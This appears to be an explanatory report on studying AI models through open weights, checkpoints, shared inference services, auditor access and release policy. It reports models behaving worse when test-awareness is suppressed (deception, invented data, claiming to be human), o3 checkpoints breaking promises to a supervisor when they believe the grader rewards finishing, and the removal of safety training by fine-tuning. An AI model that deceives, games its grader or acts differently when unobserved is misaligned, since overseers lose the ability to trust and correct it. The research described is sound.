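Open-weight models sometimes catch up with closed ones in time to be useful. Cam (2026) points to two reports from autumn 2026 in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*. Apollo Research found the open-weight GLM-5.3 reasoning, unprompted, about how its actions in training could affect its later behaviour, and Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 reasoning about how its training algorithm reinforces behaviour. Outside researchers can study the internals of GLM-5.3 to learn what leads to such reasoning, although the cause may be different in Mythos.

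### What developers found inside their own models

Developers can test methods from open-weight research directly on their closed models, and the methods mostly work. While assessing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. An activation oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 also worked, though it differed in some ways from those for open-weight models.

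Anthropic has repeatedly used steering to test whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. For Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, it built vectors from contrasting examples, as researchers do with Llama, and used them to suppress each model's representation of being tested. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a blog post quoting the Opus 4.7 system card, Mythos Preview then behaved slightly worse. In Opus 4.7, deception and important omissions increased somewhat more than in earlier models, but the effect was "still modest overall". In some steered answers the model invented data, and in others it claimed to be human. Anthropic concluded that part of the model's apparent honesty might depend on the situation looking like a test.

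Like the open-weight research, these results show that a direction calculated from contrasting examples can change how a very capable model behaves. The size of the effect is harder to compare because the published experiments used different behaviours, vectors and strengths. Steering has side effects in open-weight models, so some of the extra deception in Opus 4.7 could be damage from the method rather than behaviour the model had been holding back.

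The closest match between closed and open-weight models concerns emergent misalignment, since persona features affect it both in GPT-4o and in several open-weight models.

Outsiders hear only about the experiments on closed models that developers choose to run and publish. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts showed signs that awareness of being tested had influenced the model's choices, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Experiments on an open-weight surrogate can't provide that estimate for Mythos 5.2.

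### When a surrogate is good enough

The best argument for using open-weight models as surrogates is that the same methods keep working on different models. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and researchers have steered Llama, Gemma, Qwen, GPT-4o and Claude in much the same way. If a method works on models of different sizes from three or four open-weight families, it will probably work on a closed transformer too.

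That argument is weaker for claims about a particular feature, layer or strength, because these depend on training. Michaelov and colleagues note that a model's internal state can change abruptly when developers add more training data from similar sources. Closed models differ from their surrogates by far more than that, because their developers use undisclosed data, train them for longer on tasks with rewards, and run them behind hidden prompts and filters. Even a surrogate with identical internals could behave differently without those prompts and filters. Emergent misalignment varied a lot even between open-weight models, so one surrogate isn't enough to support a claim about how common or strong an effect is.

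Researchers can reduce the risk by testing on the closed model whatever its API allows. Someone who finds that an open-weight model relies on a particular sentence can remove that sentence from the closed model's prompt as well. With logprobs, this takes two requests. Without them, as with GPT-6 Astra, the researcher has to ask repeatedly and count the answers. If the model says "yes" with probability $p$, the standard error of the log-odds after $n$ samples is roughly

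$\dfrac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$

At $p = 0.9$, a hundred samples estimate the log-odds with a standard error of 0.33, which is enough to detect a sentence with a large effect. At $p = 0.999$, all hundred answers will usually be the same, so the researcher can't estimate the log-odds and will notice only removals that make the model much less certain.

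## What do open weights leave out, and what other forms of access exist?

Weights let researchers study a finished model in detail, but they don't show how training produced it. Explaining that usually requires the training data and copies of the model saved earlier in training, which few developers publish. The largest open-weight models are also too expensive for most research groups to run. Shared services and joint projects with developers get around some of these limits, but they make researchers dependent on whoever provides the access.

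### What the weights don't show

Suppose an open-weight model recommends lower doses for one group of patients. With the weights, researchers can look for the activations that lead to this advice and change them. They can't tell whether the model learned the bias from medical journals, from web forums or during fine-tuning. The most direct test is to train the model again without the suspected documents. If $D$ is all the training data, $S$ the suspected part and $B$ a measure of the bias, the effect of those documents is

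$B(\text{trained on } D) - B(\text{trained on } D \text{ without } S)$

This takes the data, the training code and enough computing power to repeat the training. Researchers can get a cheaper estimate from gradients. One training step on a document $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla L(z)$, so the loss on some answer $z'$ changes by approximately

$-\eta\,\nabla L(z') \cdot \nabla L(z)$

A negative result means the document made the answer more likely. Gradients change as the weights do, so researchers have to calculate them at checkpoints from throughout training. Michaelov and colleagues therefore say that research on the role of training data often needs some combination of data, checkpoints and gradients in addition to the final weights.

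Checkpoints also show when a behaviour appeared. Researchers can save their own while fine-tuning a model, as Schreiber and Goldstein did to study emergent misalignment, but only the developer can save them during the original training. If a model flatters its users, the final weights don't show whether it started doing so during pretraining or reinforcement learning.

One set of weights also can't show whether a finding would survive retraining. Training starts from random numbers and usually takes the data in random order, so a second run with the same data and code produces different weights. If a measurement varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, but a single run gives no estimate of $\sigma$. Michaelov and colleagues note that several training runs of the same model allow stronger conclusions. The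 Pythia family includes some repeated runs, but for a large model each extra run would cost about as much as the first.

### What a fully open release adds

The research institute Ai2 publishes the training data, code and checkpoints for its Olmo models. One study needed the data to examine a problem with benchmarks, which are supposed to contain problems a model hasn't seen. Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, usually by searching for matching text, but this misses rephrased questions and different problems with the same solution. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for these "semantic duplicates" in Olmo 3's training data.

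They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. An embedding model turned each piece of text into a vector, which took about two days on eight H100 processors. For each test question, they found the training texts with the most similar vectors and had a language model judge whether learning to solve one problem would be enough to solve the other.

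Every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. None of the standard filters the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. In Olmo's reinforcement learning data, they also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic. The Olmo team has since fixed this. Other developers may have made the same mistake, but outsiders can't search their data.

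Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of duplicates by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a test. They then compared its accuracy on both halves before and after fine-tuning. The gains below are in percentage points.

| Test | Duplicates used | Gain on questions with duplicates | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Exact or semantic | About 20 | About 20 |
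| ZebraLogic | Exact | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MBPP | Exact | 17 | 9 |
| MBPP | Semantic | 2 | 7 |

The model improved even on questions whose duplicates it hadn't trained on. Its scores on related tests mostly stayed the same, which suggests it got better at these particular tests and not at reasoning in general. This evidence is weak for MuSR because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test.

In another experiment, they added duplicates at the rate they had estimated from the training data, 4 in every 10,000 examples. Scores on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. They had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data, so the experiment shows what contamination at this rate could do but doesn't measure how much any published score is inflated. With Qwen's weights, they could measure the effect of adding duplicates, but only Qwen's developers can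 check how many were already in the training data.

*Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), from Ai2, describes studies that relied on Ai2's open releases, including one on demographic bias in clinical uses and one on how models reason about drug names. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay calls releasing weights without the data "open distribution", because people can run the model but can't see how its developers built it.

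### What it costs to run a large model

A model with $N$ billion weights, stored at $b$ bits each, takes up $N \times b / 8$ gigabytes. The table shows the memory required, with the minimum number of 80-gigabyte processors in brackets.

| Weights | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB (1) | 8 GB (1) | 4 GB (1) |
| 70 billion | 140 GB (2) | 70 GB (1) | 35 GB (1) |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB (25) | 1,000 GB (13) | 500 GB (7) |
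| 2.4 trillion, such as Qwen3.8-Max | 4,800 GB (60) | 2,400 GB (30) | 1,200 GB (15) |

A model with a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each needs thirteen processors, which would cost $325,000 at about $25,000 each. Processors usually come in machines of eight, so a research group would need two machines and software that splits the model between them. Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different weights. Storing each weight in fewer bits saves memory but slightly changes the hidden states.

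These figures don't include space for activations, which researchers who study model internals need to store. DeepSeek R1 has 61 layers and hidden states of 7,168 numbers. Saving the embeddings and every layer's output at 16 bits takes about 0.9 megabytes per token, so a million tokens would fill about 890 gigabytes. Computing gradients also takes extra memory on the processors.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 papers on model internals and recorded the largest open-weight model each one studied. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, that model scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gets 25%. Much better open-weight models were available by then. The researchers suspect that hardware and engineering were part of the reason, because models above about 70 billion weights are much harder to run, even for well-equipped groups.

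The sample ends in 2024, but newer studies such as *SteerScope* and *AuditBench* also use models far smaller than the largest available. Researchers can afford to fine-tune many small models, though. *Pando* fine-tuned 720, which would be unaffordable if each had a trillion weights.

### Sharing one copy of a model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers perform all four operations on large open-weight models without running the models on their own machines. Its NNsight software builds a graph for each experiment, in which some connections copy values out of the model and others put values back in. An experiment can't use a value from a late layer to change an earlier layer in the same run, because the late value would then depend on itself. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that, apart from this limit, NNsight can express any experiment that researchers could write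 locally with the usual tools.

Running the experiment on the server that hosts the model also avoids large downloads. A hidden state of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 33 kilobytes at 16 bits. To build a steering vector from 1,000 pairs of prompts, a researcher would need 2,000 hidden states, or about 66 megabytes. With NNsight, the server can average them and return only the vector.

NDIF keeps this affordable by loading the model once and running many people's experiments on that copy, including some that take less than a second. On an ordinary research cluster, each group reserves processors and loads its own copy.

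The service is free, and NDIF's *Get Started* explains how to register for a key. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one. People elsewhere can run the NNsight software on their own hardware. Michaelov and colleagues also mention eDIF, a European counterpart to NDIF. NDIF's Workbench website lets users run experiments without writing code.

NDIF's main limit is its choice of models. NDIF names Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, and its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists gpt-oss-20B. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Users can have others loaded on demand, including checkpoints, which would help researchers study when a behaviour appeared. Like Tinker, NDIF offers no closed models.

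### What outside evaluators need

For closed models, the strongest case for deeper access comes from auditing, where outsiders test a model for problems its developer may have missed or not disclosed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that auditors who can only send prompts can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out, because there are far too many possible prompts to try. They also can't test the model separately from its filters. It also argues that their results depend on which prompts they think of, and that a developer who knows the test can fix the answers without fixing the underlying problem. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation may not match how it reached the answer.

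The paper's alternative relies on the same operations as other research on internals. With gradients, auditors can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. They can fine-tune a model to see whether a dangerous ability that seems to be gone comes back. They can also attack the hidden state directly, by looking for a small change $\delta$ that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible:

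$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid h + \delta)$

If even the best change of size $\varepsilon$ to the hidden state fails, so will any prompt that moves it by less. This could give auditors more confidence than a list of failed prompts. However, the search may miss the best change. It may also succeed with hidden states that no prompt produces, and so exaggerate the danger.

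Some problems don't show up in the weights, so the paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access, which lets auditors see training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Developers worry that auditors could leak a model. The paper proposes three kinds of safeguard. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model, then run their code on the real one through an API that doesn't let them copy the weights. They could work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Or contracts and laws could bind them to confidentiality, as in financial auditing. An API could still expose the weights, because certain combinations of weights and activations might let an auditor reconstruct them.

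When the paper came out in 2024, all known outside audits of the leading closed models were black-box. Since then, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has added provisions on "heightened" access for evaluation teams. These cover access to a version of the model trained only to be helpful, if the developer has one, and the security risks developers should consider. Meanwhile, ordinary access has narrowed. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning API, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't return logprobs. In *Third-party model access*, Nardo uses "model access gap" for the difference between what a lab's employees and outsiders can do with a model, and thinks it could grow.

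Newer tests such as AuditBench give mixed evidence on how much auditors gain from seeing a model's internals. The paper is probably right that auditors should have more than black-box access, but being able to fine-tune the model and control its raw input may help them more than seeing its activations.

### Joint projects with a developer

Outsiders can also study a closed model by working with its developer. In July 2026, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research published a study of checkpoints from the training of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning had taught the model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This is hard to test because a model that does what the grader rewards behaves just like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

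Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents describing the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that would let them complete a coding task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

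| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. These checkpoints came from a training run without safety training, so the numbers don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

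The researchers also tested whether the model would adopt a harmless coding style, such as single or double quotes. They used three styles, six pairings of authorities (the grader, OpenAI's leadership, users and EU law) and two directions for each pairing, which required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Over the four checkpoints, the grader's influence grew in every pairing that included it. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so it's unlikely that later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better. The increase was clear in two of the four main coding tests, but results were mixed in the other two.

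The method requires updating weights but not reading or changing activations, so a fine-tuning API could support much of it on a finished model. OpenAI's API couldn't have been used to study how o3 changed during training, because it didn't offer the checkpoints needed. Even within the project, OpenAI did most of the training.

Outsiders can repeat part of the work on open-weight models. Højmark and colleagues did so with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original model and 86 in a version whose training by Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had taught it to cheat on coding tests. But outsiders can't check the trend in o3 without the checkpoints. The trend also comes from a single training run, and nobody outside OpenAI can find out whether it would appear in another.

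The table compares the ways to perform the four operations without holding the weights.

| Arrangement | Models | Read and write activations | Compute gradients | Update weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF with NNsight | Open-weight | Yes | Yes | Yes, within an experiment |
| Black-box evaluation | Closed | No | No | No |
| Auditing API that protects the weights (mostly a proposal) | Closed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
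| Work at the developer's offices | Closed | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| Apollo and OpenAI's study | o3 checkpoints | Not part of the method | Only for fine-tuning | Yes, full fine-tuning |

### Should developers publish their strongest weights?

All these arrangements would matter less if developers released the weights of their strongest models. The main argument against doing so is that they can't take the weights back. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do with a model on its own servers: monitor its use, limit or cut off access, fix its safeguards and shut it down. The developer can't do any of this with a downloaded copy.

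Users can also remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. Others removed protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning API, but the provider of a closed model can notice this and cut off access. Because modified versions can behave so differently, Toh and Jain argue that a safety test of the original provides little information about the versions people will use.

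One proposal would create three tiers of access. Models for learning would be open to everyone, and models for research and development would have controls that tighten as capability increases. Frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations, with no public download. Each model would be placed in the highest tier indicated by any of four criteria: its capability, its autonomy, the areas where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. A moderately capable model that can act for long periods without supervision could therefore end up in the top tier. Auditors would get access by arrangement to models in the upper two tiers.

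Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of open release in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November. They point out that outsiders can check an open-weight model for bugs and biases and compare the developer's claims with the model's behaviour. Other researchers can repeat experiments, and security teams can test the same model an attacker would use. The framework comes from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its GLM models and so has an interest in how open release is judged.

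Tse and colleagues agree with much of the case against release. They say developers should set stricter limits for open-weight models, because releasing the weights removes most later controls. They also recommend that, before release, a developer fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as possible and judge the risk by the result. If the risk from both the original and modified versions is broadly acceptable, the developer can publish the weights. If it is tolerable only with extra precautions, the developer should restrict or stage access, and if it is unacceptable, the developer should suspend the release.

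Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more people got access, including through an API, and the weights came last. This delays outside research on the model's internals but doesn't prevent it.

The two frameworks differ most over whether tests before release can be good enough. A developer can try to remove its own safeguards, but someone may find a better method a year later, when it is too late to withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues report that current safeguards often fail after a few steps of fine-tuning. They consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, because users can't reactivate knowledge that a model never had. Users can still supply that knowledge in a prompt, however.

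The risks and research benefits of releasing a model's weights also depend on which models are already public. If a similar model is public, releasing another adds little risk but also gives researchers less that is new to study, although a second model helps them check whether a finding is general. Releasing a model far more capable than those already public would be the most useful for research but also the most dangerous.

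Researchers could do most research on such a model by performing the four operations on the developer's servers, but a government can end that access, as can the developer. Stanford HAI reports that in 2026 a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fully offline. Researchers with downloaded weights could have continued their experiments.

A developer can also keep a model closed at first and publish its weights later, which avoids an early release that it couldn't withdraw. By the time the company retires the model, stronger open-weight models may already be available, so publishing the old weights would probably add little risk. Researchers could then repeat earlier experiments on the model and study its internals for the first time.
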